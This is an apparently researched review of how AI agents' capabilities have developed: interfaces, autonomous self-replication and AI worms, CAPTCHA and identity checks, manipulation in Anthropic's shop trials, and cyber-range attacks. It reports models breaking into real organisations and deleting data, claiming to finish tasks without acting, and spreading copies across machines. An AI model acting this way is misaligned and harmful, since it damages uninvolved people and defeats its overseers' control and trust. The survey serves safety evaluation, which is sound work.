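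In *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) had already expected the two kinds of agent to converge as models improved, and saw advantages in combining them.

The 2024 and 2026 results can't be compared directly, because the tasks, models and harnesses all changed. They are consistent with structured interfaces helping older models a lot and newer ones much less. If so, a new protocol would now add little to any step agents can already do on a website, though it could still matter where no usable website exists.

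### How well agents use screens now

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists 86.0% as the best score for a screen-only agent in August 2026. That agent used Claude Fable 5. The best screen-only model in July 2025 scored 43.9%, and people score about 72%. The highest overall score was 90.2%, by an agent that could also run code, so code adds at most a few points at the top of the table.

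More recent models do a little better. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran screen-only agents on 50 tasks chosen to represent the whole benchmark. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 91.6%. That figure includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the official 86.0%.

OSWorld is an imperfect test of how well an agent uses a screen. Epoch AI found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, and could replace much of the clicking with code in another 30%. Even a screen-only agent can open a terminal window and type into it. Epoch also judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, so scores around 90% may be close to the practical limit. Most of the tasks would take a person only a few minutes.

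In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's best score on OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks, was 76.9%, at an average of about 21 minutes per task. METR estimated in July 2025 that computer use trailed software by about two years. The new scores don't provide an updated figure, but they show that screens are no longer a general barrier for the best agents.

The harness can still make a large difference. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% on OSWorld through a plain harness and 75.6% through OpenAI's Codex. At the medium setting, it scored higher through the plain harness (75.6%) than through Codex (67.6%). Both differences are larger than any that Aggarwal and Welleck found between screen and API. A small gap between interfaces in a single experiment could easily come from differences in harness quality.

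### Time and cost

Structured interfaces still save time. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the same model finished 15% to 44% sooner from the command line than through the screen. These averages could overstate the command line's advantage because they include failed tasks, and an agent that finds no suitable command may give up quickly. The results for the agent with the repaired library are better evidence. It passed more tasks than the best screen agent and took 163 seconds on average, compared with 456 for the screen agent, although it also used a newer model.

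Screen agents are slow mainly because they need a new screenshot and another model call each time they check the screen, while one API request can return a whole list. Agents can save time by planning several actions at once. GPT-6 Astra averaged 127 seconds per OSWorld task when it could send actions in batches, and 183 seconds when Aggarwal and colleagues limited it to one action per screenshot. Its score was the same in both cases.

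A faster connection to the screen didn't help. The researchers cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to a few hundredths of a second at most, and the average task took GPT-6 Astra 99 seconds instead of 90. Screenshots now arrived before the application had reacted, so the agent might open a "Save As" window, not see it in the screenshot and have to look again. The researchers attributed this to training, because the models had not learned to work at different speeds. In this case, familiarity with the interface mattered more than its technical quality.

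Short screen tasks are cheap in absolute terms. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its low reasoning setting, cost $0.11 per OSWorld task. GPT-6 Astra cost $0.71 at the much higher setting it needed to match Gemini's score. Longer tasks cost much more, and GPT-6 Astra averaged $7.39 on OSWorld 2.0 at its high setting.

Good research directly comparing the cost of screens and APIs is hard to find. In *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, the software vendor Reflex reported using 551,000 tokens (the units of text that models process and developers charge for) through the screen and 12,000 through an API on one administration page. A single page chosen by a vendor can't establish a general ratio, but it is plausible that screens generally cost more.

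The remaining advantage matters more when an agent has to act often. Eleven cents wouldn't stop an agent from opening one account or renting one server, but an agent making a hundred thousand small transactions at that price would pay $11,000 and might not be worth running without an API.

### Attacks on simulated networks

These comparisons all use harmless tasks, but in *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested a dangerous capability. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and tested whether a model could break in and reach at least one important machine or set of data. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks with an ordinary command line and on 37 with a toolkit that accepted higher-level instructions.

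The difference is far larger than any in the harmless tests, but only part of it comes from the interface. The model chose each step, and software written with expert knowledge carried it out, so the toolkit supplied skill as well as a simpler set of actions. The model mostly failed with an ordinary command line, even though that is also a structured interface. Working at a higher level helped because the model had fewer decisions to make and fewer details to get wrong.

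Singer and colleagues also found that the toolkit mattered more than model size. With it, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 could complete attacks on most of the networks. If that holds elsewhere, testing a model with basic tools could badly underestimate what someone could do with the same model and a good toolkit.

In an earlier version of the study, models with the toolkit fully compromised five of ten networks and partly compromised four others, but failed almost completely without it. According to Anthropic's summary of that version, the networks had no active defenders, and the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. The results therefore don't show that the toolkit would work as well on a real company's network.

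Newer models need the toolkit less. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Bruce Schneier, January 2026) quotes an Anthropic update reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with only standard tools.

On one of the networks, the toolkit brought forward the ability to complete the attack by roughly eight months. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.5 could complete the attack there only with the toolkit, while Sonnet 4.5 did so without it in some trials. Singer and colleagues first described the toolkit in January 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 came out that September. The lead could have been longer, because Sonnet 3.5 had been available since 2024, before anyone had published a toolkit like this for it.

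## Which steps of autonomous replication have agents mastered, and in what order?

If interface structure decides which capabilities emerge first, agents should master the documented steps of a dangerous chain before the ambiguous and opposed ones. Autonomous replication is the best chain for testing this because researchers have measured its steps both separately and together. The 2025 results partly fit. As predicted, agents could rent computers and failed at identity checks, but they were also bad at keeping software running on computers they already controlled, which is ordinary technical work. By 2026 the best agents could do much of that work. In the main new experiments they also took over computers instead of renting them, so they never faced an identity check.

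### The four parts of replication

To build RepliBench, which came out in April 2025, AISI worked backwards from an AI system that replicates across the internet. Its researchers listed what such a system would need, split each need into smaller skills, and stopped when a skill was small enough to test. They ended up with four parts, 20 families of tasks and 86 individual tasks. ("Weights" is another word for a model's parameters.)

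| Part | What the agent must do | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model out of a controlled system | Move weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength |
| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power | Sign up for a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks |
| Replicating onto computers | Install and start a working copy | Deploy copies across a network, each able to do the same |
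| Persistence | Keep access, and stay outside human control | Build a system for coordinating many machines, following a fixed specification |

A model probably can't replicate if it fails at a necessary step. Even if it passes every test, it might be unable to combine the steps, and AISI doesn't claim that passing shows it can.

AISI reported results for five leading models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families by the lenient pass@10 measure, and above 50% on the hardest variants of 9 families.

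The agents rented servers and handled cryptocurrency well, and they had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They all failed a know-your-customer (KYC) check that required a photograph of an invented person and a matching identity card. They also had trouble getting model weights past realistic defences and setting up agents that would keep running.

The claim about interfaces predicts that agents will learn to rent a server before they learn to pass an identity check. Persuasion fits this claim less well, because a conversation comes with no documentation, though simulated people may be easier to persuade than real ones.

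The KYC failure is weak evidence about how agents cope with resistance, because it partly reflects a missing skill. Many of the models' identity cards were crude drawings, which would fail the check whether or not anyone at the bank was suspicious. AISI expected scores to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since the test.

AISI's use of simulated services may also explain some of the order. A simulated cloud provider has little need to block agents, so obtaining resources from it is easier than from a real one. Installing software, by contrast, is much the same on a test network as on a real one. When Kinniment and colleagues tested agents on real web services in 2023, the agents often couldn't create an account.

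Some models avoided tasks they might have been able to do. They claimed to have finished without taking any action, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. If a model was equally good at renting a server and forging a document but more reluctant to forge, its scores would still show the predicted order.

### Why lasting deployments were hard

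Setting up a lasting deployment mostly involves working at a command line with documented software, sometimes to a written specification. If a structured interface were enough for agents to master a step early, this should have been one of the first.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a smaller benchmark, had a similar result. It gave eight models five tasks on the same command line, ranging from copying a file to placing a copy on another machine. The models completed 26 of the 40 model-task pairs. The researchers concluded that the tasks limiting performance were those in which a program had to outlast the one that started it or a copy had to reach another machine.

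Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed two each. We wouldn't expect that if the tasks were simply too difficult for models of the time. Some of the failures could be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt per task, or to unwillingness.

Slow feedback is a more plausible reason for the difficulty of persistence than a poor interface. An agent renting a server learns within a few minutes whether it worked, but a deployment that will fail tomorrow can look exactly like one that will keep running, so the agent gets no error message while it still has time to fix the problem. Lasting deployments also tend to have more parts, spread over more machines, and a mistake in any of them can stop the whole system. Persistence is also partly an opposed step, because AISI's definition includes avoiding human control for long periods.

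AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* has later results. On a set of 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were still strongest at obtaining computing power and money, and weakest at replicating and persisting.

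AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, and had seen none try spontaneously. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could replicate under those conditions.

### From breaking in to a working copy

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested several of the steps as one chain in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Agents built on Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the open-weight model Qwen instead.

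Three generations of Claude show the order in which the steps became reliable. The table gives the share of runs that reached each point, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

| Model | Release | Controlled the server | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
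| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |

A run has to pass each point to reach the next, so some decline from left to right is inevitable, but the step where the most runs failed differed between models. Opus 4 controlled the server in all 36 runs but copied the weights in only 8. Opus 4.5 copied them in 32 of 37 runs, but only 6 of the 26 copies it started worked. Of the 34 copies Opus 4.6 started, 29 worked.

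Breaking in therefore came before copying and running a model. The claim about interfaces predicts the reverse, because an opponent would normally resist the break-in, while the rest is documented software work. However, the break-in was unusually easy. Each server had a single simple weakness and none of a company's normal defences, so in practice nobody was opposing the agent. The results do show that documented steps can still be hard when they are long and have many ways to fail.

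Other models improved too. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 132 runs, but GPT-5.4, from March 2026, produced them in 12 of 36 (33%). Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on one data-centre graphics processor, also succeeded in 33% of runs. Newer models have probably exceeded these rates.

Refusals greatly affect some of the figures. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to about 15%. The lower figure is more relevant to how the model would behave when asked than to what it can do.

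Many of the remaining failures came from the harness. A larger Qwen model controlled the server in 30 of 47 runs, but the second agent, which was meant to do the copying, started in only 15 of those. The researchers had split the work because a single agent would have run out of room in its context, the text a model can take into account at once. They attributed most of the failures after this point to full contexts and transfer timeouts rather than to limits in the models' ability. All nine copies that received their weights worked.

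In some successful runs, agents avoided the long transfer. They worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from a public website, though nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did this most often. Using a documented public service let the agents skip one of the most troublesome steps in the chain.

Results from different studies don't fit into a single timeline, because differences in harness and set-up can outweigh a generation or more of progress in models. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a model much older and smaller than Opus 4 copied itself in 70% of trials after researchers gave it direct access to the target machine. Opus 4 succeeded in only 6% of runs, even though it got into the server every time.

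### Can the copies make copies?

Replication becomes self-sustaining only if each copy can repeat the process. Air and colleagues tested this with the larger Qwen model by starting new runs from successful copies. The original succeeded in 19% of runs, the first copy in 9% of runs against a new server, and the next copy in 6%. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.1% chance of producing three copies in a row with one attempt at each step.

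A copy that can keep trying is much more likely to replicate. At a 9% success rate, it would need about 11 attempts on average to make another copy. If each attempt took an hour, that would take about half a day, as long as the copy had enough equally vulnerable servers and nobody removed it. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

In one longer demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others across three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and didn't intervene again. A single demonstration shows that the chain is possible, but not how often it would work.

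The agent was told which server to attack, and that server needed a graphics processor with enough memory for the model. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such processors is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

### A worm with ready-made deployment tools

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one around an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics processor. They released it 15 times on a closed network of 33 simulated machines and let it run for seven days each time. In an average run, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. It ran its model on the machines it took over, so it needed no paid computing power.

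Breaking in was the hard step this time. The agent correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts but gained control in only 44%. Once it had control, it installed a working copy of the agent 88% of the time. In the Palisade tests, Opus 4 had broken in easily but had trouble installing a copy.

The main reason is that the researchers had built tools for installation. At first the agent kept making errors setting up its own software on a new machine. The researchers then packaged the procedure into a few simple commands and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. They attributed the worm's abilities to its harness, including its "structured interfaces" for acting on other machines.

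This is good evidence that a cleaner interface can change which step of a dangerous chain is hardest. The size of the effect is unclear because Guan and colleagues describe the earlier failures only in general terms. The tools also contained the researchers' expertise, as did the toolkit that Singer and colleagues built for attacks on simulated networks.

The 88% figure also doesn't cover installing the model, because the copies in the main experiment used models that were already running on shared processors. In a separate test where the agent had to do this too, it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

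The worm experiment also roughly tests whether documentation helps. Some machines had publicly documented flaws, and others had more general weaknesses that the agent had to work out for itself. Averaged across machines, the agent gained control in 52% of attempts on those with documented flaws and 55% on the others. Documentation gave no overall advantage, though it may have helped the agent with problems that were otherwise harder.

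The agent's familiarity with a system seems to have mattered more. Success rates were 63% and 72% in the two categories of attack that mostly involved well-known Linux systems, and 34% to 49% in the other categories, which included web applications and Windows machines. Guan and colleagues note that most of the material on managing Windows in models' training data assumes a graphical interface, while the agent had to use text commands. They also found that the agent had more trouble interpreting Windows output, so both familiarity and interface structure could have contributed to the gap.

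### Small models on cheap devices

If a worm needs a data-centre processor, most of the world's devices can't run its model. To see whether that limit would last, Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic tested small models on the kind of hardware found in smart ovens and television boxes (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, October 2026). A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

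Speed and memory are still serious limits. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes because no single box had enough memory. The boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 in total, and the model ran slowly.

The researchers tested the whole chain on a simulated network of eight devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Scoring each step separately, as RepliBench does, would have made these models look closer to replication than they were.

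Small models did better when they left notes for later copies of themselves. According to Nolan, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes served as the documentation that the devices lacked. If agents can do this more widely, an undocumented system may hold back only the first few agents that encounter it.

Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Matching GLM-5.2 would only mean completing the simplified test. The researchers had removed some of the security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

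Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Nolan quotes him as saying that even with these advantages, the experiment didn't demonstrate what its headline suggested.

Kurtzer is right that the experiment can't show whether a worm could get into real devices. But it does test whether a model can install and run itself on unfamiliar hardware, which is close to the work that agents found hardest in 2025. Zhou and Freeman presented replication by small models as a forecast, and reported that current small models fail. If the forecast is right, they still expect such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double, but to be hard to shut down.

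### Routes around the hard steps

By 2026 researchers had shown ways around three of the steps that agents found hard in RepliBench. An agent that uses an open-weight model doesn't have to extract weights from a guarded system. An agent that takes over computers doesn't have to earn money or pass an identity check to rent them. And a worm with many copies doesn't have to keep control of any particular machine, since surviving copies can retake machines their owners have cleaned.

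The studies differ so much in how the agent obtained its computers, and in what stood in its way, that they naturally disagree about which step is hardest:

| Study | How the agent got computers | What stood in its way | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Rented them from simulated providers | Simulated sign-up and identity checks | Identity checks and lasting deployments |
| Air and colleagues | Broke into a named server | One simple weakness and no defences | Copying the model and getting it to work |
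| Guan and colleagues | Broke into machines on a closed network | At least one weakness per machine and no defences | Breaking in |
| Zhou and Freeman | Spread to simulated devices | No login | Combining the steps, for small models |

The researchers mostly chose these routes for the agents. They instructed the agents to break in or to spread, so the results can't show that an agent blocked by an identity check would turn to theft. The public download in the Palisade tests is the clearest case of agents finding an easier route on their own.

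Still, the new routes change how much protection an identity check provides. In the worm experiment, the agent gained control in 44% of attempts, and in the separate test it installed a full copy with its model 69% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a success rate of roughly 30% per attempt, without the agent having to pass an identity check. The rate would be lower on a well-defended network, possibly close to zero.

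An agent that takes over computers has to get past network defenders instead of a bank. Testing whether agents can avoid the hard steps therefore requires active defenders, which none of these experiments had. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about AI spreading on its own. A criminal could also supply what an agent lacks, such as a list of targets or an account.

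Replication therefore only partly supports the claim about interfaces. The claim correctly predicts that agents would rent servers before they could pass identity checks, and the worm's installation tools show that a better interface can make a hard step easy. But it doesn't explain why agents could break into a simple server before they could reliably install software on it. The length of a step, how quickly the agent learns of a mistake, and how well the harness manages the work seem to matter at least as much as the interface.

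Researchers have barely tested whether agents can persist when people try to stop them. Air and colleagues stopped their longest chain after less than three hours, and nobody tried to remove the Toronto worm during its seven days. Developers also now have less reason to measure replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped replication from the thresholds that trigger its stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't hold back a release.

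## Do identity checks and live opponents still stop agents?

Some identity checks and live opponents still stop agents. In 2026 tests, the best agents solved most simple CAPTCHAs and broke into a hardened company network that nobody was watching. They did much worse when a CAPTCHA also checked how they had reached the answer. In late 2025, people could still talk agents into bad deals. Very little public evidence shows whether agents can beat a security team that notices them and responds.

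### What an opponent changes

When too many programs solve a CAPTCHA, the firm that runs it can switch to a different puzzle, whereas a spreadsheet doesn't get harder when agents learn to use it. Success rates against an opponent therefore go out of date quickly, and they can fall as well as rise.

Opponents also hide their rules. A cloud API returns a named error when a request is wrong, but a bank that explained exactly why it rejected an application would help the next fraudster. The agent may be refused without a reason, or it may open an account that the bank freezes a week later.

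Against live opponents, a failed attempt can also lead to the agent losing its access. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the agent knows how to do all of them, but each step has a 5% chance of setting off an alert that leads someone to cut it off. The agent would finish only about 19% of the time (0.95^32). In a test without live opponents, nobody responds to the alerts, so the same agent would finish every time.

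### CAPTCHAs and bot detection

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to tell people from programs, such as dragging a piece into place or clicking pictures in the right order. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 kinds of modern puzzle in a simulation. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and even the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, did far worse.

A year later, agents could solve most of the simpler puzzles. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten kinds of simulated puzzle. They then made the test more realistic by surrounding the puzzles with distracting content, by making some of them harder, or by checking whether the agent's clicks and drags were consistent with actually solving the puzzle. The three strongest models had these success rates:

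| Condition | Kinds of puzzle | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page | 10 | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Cluttered page | 10 | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder puzzles | 5 | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Solving process also checked | 8 | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

Checking the process made the biggest difference for Opus 4.6. On the same eight kinds of puzzle, its success rate was 88.0% when only the answer counted. A model can apparently find the right answer without producing the sequence of actions that the check requires.

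Puzzles that Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 45% of the time are still a weak barrier if the website allows retries. With three independent tries, the model would get through about 83% of the time (1 − 0.55^3). But its success rate varied from 12.5% on one kind of puzzle to about 90% on another, and on the kind that agents found hardest, no model passed more than about 20% of the time. A firm could use that kind more often, but its customers have to solve the puzzles too, which limits how hard it can make them.

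Song and colleagues didn't try to reproduce every feature of commercial bot detection, so real websites may be harder than the simulation. But the models they tested are from early 2026, and newer ones are better at using screens.

Results from real websites are scarce, partly because researchers try to keep CAPTCHAs out of their tests. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that this is getting harder because sites such as Amazon now sometimes show CAPTCHAs or deny access when they suspect automation. Benchmarks also treat these failures inconsistently, which distorts comparisons between agents. A benchmark that leaves out blocked attempts measures how well an agent uses websites that let it in.

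*AgentBay* (2025) reports that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 36% of its CAPTCHA attempts in what the paper describes as real-world web automation. A person who took over could finish the check in 15 to 20 seconds on average. The paper presents a system for handing control to people, so its creators had an interest in showing that agents need help. If the figures are about right, CAPTCHAs do little to stop an agent that has a willing human helper.

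### Phone numbers and identity documents

The most useful evidence on phone checks comes from a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access that Anthropic had not intended. The model needed a phone number to register an email address with a real service. It tried to buy a number and failed, so the check worked. But the model then did without that service and still completed the sign-up for which it had wanted the email address.

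We can't estimate a pass rate from one case, but it shows that a check protects only the service that uses it. Suppose an agent needs an account with any one of 20 interchangeable providers, and each provider independently stops it 90% of the time. The chance that all 20 stop it is about 12% (0.9^20). If the agent instead needed an account at one particular bank, the same check would stop it 90% of the time. Real providers aren't fully independent, since an agent that lacks a document will lack it everywhere.

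No one seems to have published a pass rate for agents facing a KYC check at a real bank or payment firm. The main evidence is still AISI's simulated check, which every model failed in 2025. Researchers can't easily run the real test, because giving a bank an invented identity would normally be fraud.

A convincing picture may not be enough at a real bank. The bank can compare an application with other records, where an invented person doesn't appear, and it can keep monitoring the account after it opens. Real KYC is therefore probably harder for an agent than the simulated check, at least when the agent works alone.

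### People who bargain and deceive

Opponents can also try to exploit the agent. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, ran *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, named Claudius, lost money. Staff goaded it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point it also insisted that it was a human wearing a blue blazer.

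Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a longer trial with better models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius also had better tools, which let it look up customers and suppliers, see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and take payment before placing an order. It now had instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

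This is roughly what we would expect if clean interfaces help with cooperative work. Claudius became much better at finding goods, setting prices and completing sales with honest customers. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the tools, because the model changed too. Anthropic thought the tools and compulsory checks helped a lot.

Claudius remained easy to manipulate. One employee claimed, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI chief executive. Claudius accepted this and, after some further confusion, announced that a member of staff had been elected as the actual chief executive. It was also ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a security job at $10 an hour,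 below California's minimum wage.

Adding a second agent as a supervisor didn't solve the problem. The supervisor, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of free items. But it also tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model, so they shared many weaknesses.

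Some of the improvement may also have come from weaker opposition, since Anthropic acknowledges that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. When Anthropic then gave Wall Street Journal reporters control of a shop, they found new ways to get things for free.

Anthropic suspected that many of the failures came from training models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the weakness may not last, since developers can train an agent to bargain harder. According to Anthropic, a later model, Claude Fable 5, fixed prices in a business evaluation, although it had previously described price fixing as unethical.

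*Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes how Anthropic had moved from a shop to a marketplace by April 2026, again with real money and real goods. A marketplace could be used to measure how much more an agent loses when the other trader is trying to exploit it, which the shop didn't measure. The agent would have to deal with both deliberately dishonest traders and honest ones offering similar goods.

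These trials tested whether people could deceive an agent, not the reverse. Claudius had to answer everyone who contacted it, whereas an agent committing fraud chooses its targets and can move on after a refusal. Claudius's failures are therefore better evidence about whether an agent could keep money than about whether it could steal it.

### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can safely measure attacks. AISI's ranges require an agent to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself, and in 2026 models beat them in quick succession.

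The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network, was the first network that an agent fully compromised. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

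OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI believes cyberattack abilities increasingly come from general progress in programming and autonomy, not from specific training in attacks. That weakens the idea that these abilities emerged early mainly because developers invested in them.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview also beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. The Decoder noted that AISI was already building harder tests with active defences.

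| Reported | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

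Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI deliberately left a way into its earlier ranges but planted none in this one, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both Astra models had to find their own way in, and AISI observed them doing original security research, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

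*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The widely reported figures of about five hours and $50 are for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Even twelve successes out of twelve leave some uncertainty about reliability, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times.

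AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public can get them to do. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started as an attacker with a foothold would. The result is therefore weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about taking over the network once inside.

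The network was also small, had no cloud systems or real users, and ran without one of the standard Windows protections. Some of these differences could make a real company easier to attack. Real users make mistakes, for instance, and a larger network has more ways in.

The most important limit on what this shows about live opponents is that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no AI system responding to incidents. An agent could try something, fail, learn from the result and try again, for 15 hours or more. Although the network's owner didn't want the agent there, the network behaved much like a difficult structured interface. It followed fixed rules and gave quick feedback, and failures were rarely final.

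Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, reports tests on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. In a separate set of 22 narrower challenges, which included evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once. Evasion tasks differ from facing a team that changes its defences during an attack.

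Safeguards would also offer less protection once comparable open-weight models exist, because users can remove the safeguards from those models. In 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight equivalent would appear in the first half of 2027. AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps.

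### Break-ins on real systems

Agents have also broken into systems belonging to people uninvolved in the tests. Anthropic has disclosed four such incidents, involving seven runs and four Claude models. In each case, the instructions described a simulated exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. The models had no cyber safeguards.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked real organisations.

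Anthropic first thought that the models had believed they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that they had tended to disregard evidence to the contrary and had pursued the task recklessly. Their motives matter less here than the fact that they got into real networks. Some of the runs involved more than a day of active work.

We can't estimate from these incidents how often such attacks succeed. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases where a model had caused serious harm, not for every failed attempt on a real system, and the organisations that the models reached may have been unusually easy targets. The four incidents show that some real defences fail, but they are weak evidence about a typical bank's defences.

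AISI reported a similar incident in its own testing, in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. It later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued an attack that nobody had authorised. In July, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had reached the open web during a test and hacked a startup, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

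The Australian case shows how long an intrusion can go unreported. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent reached four Australian government systems on 18 June 2026. One was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (Open Magazine, 2026) adds that the agent had got past access controls and that the prime minister ordered a forensic investigation.

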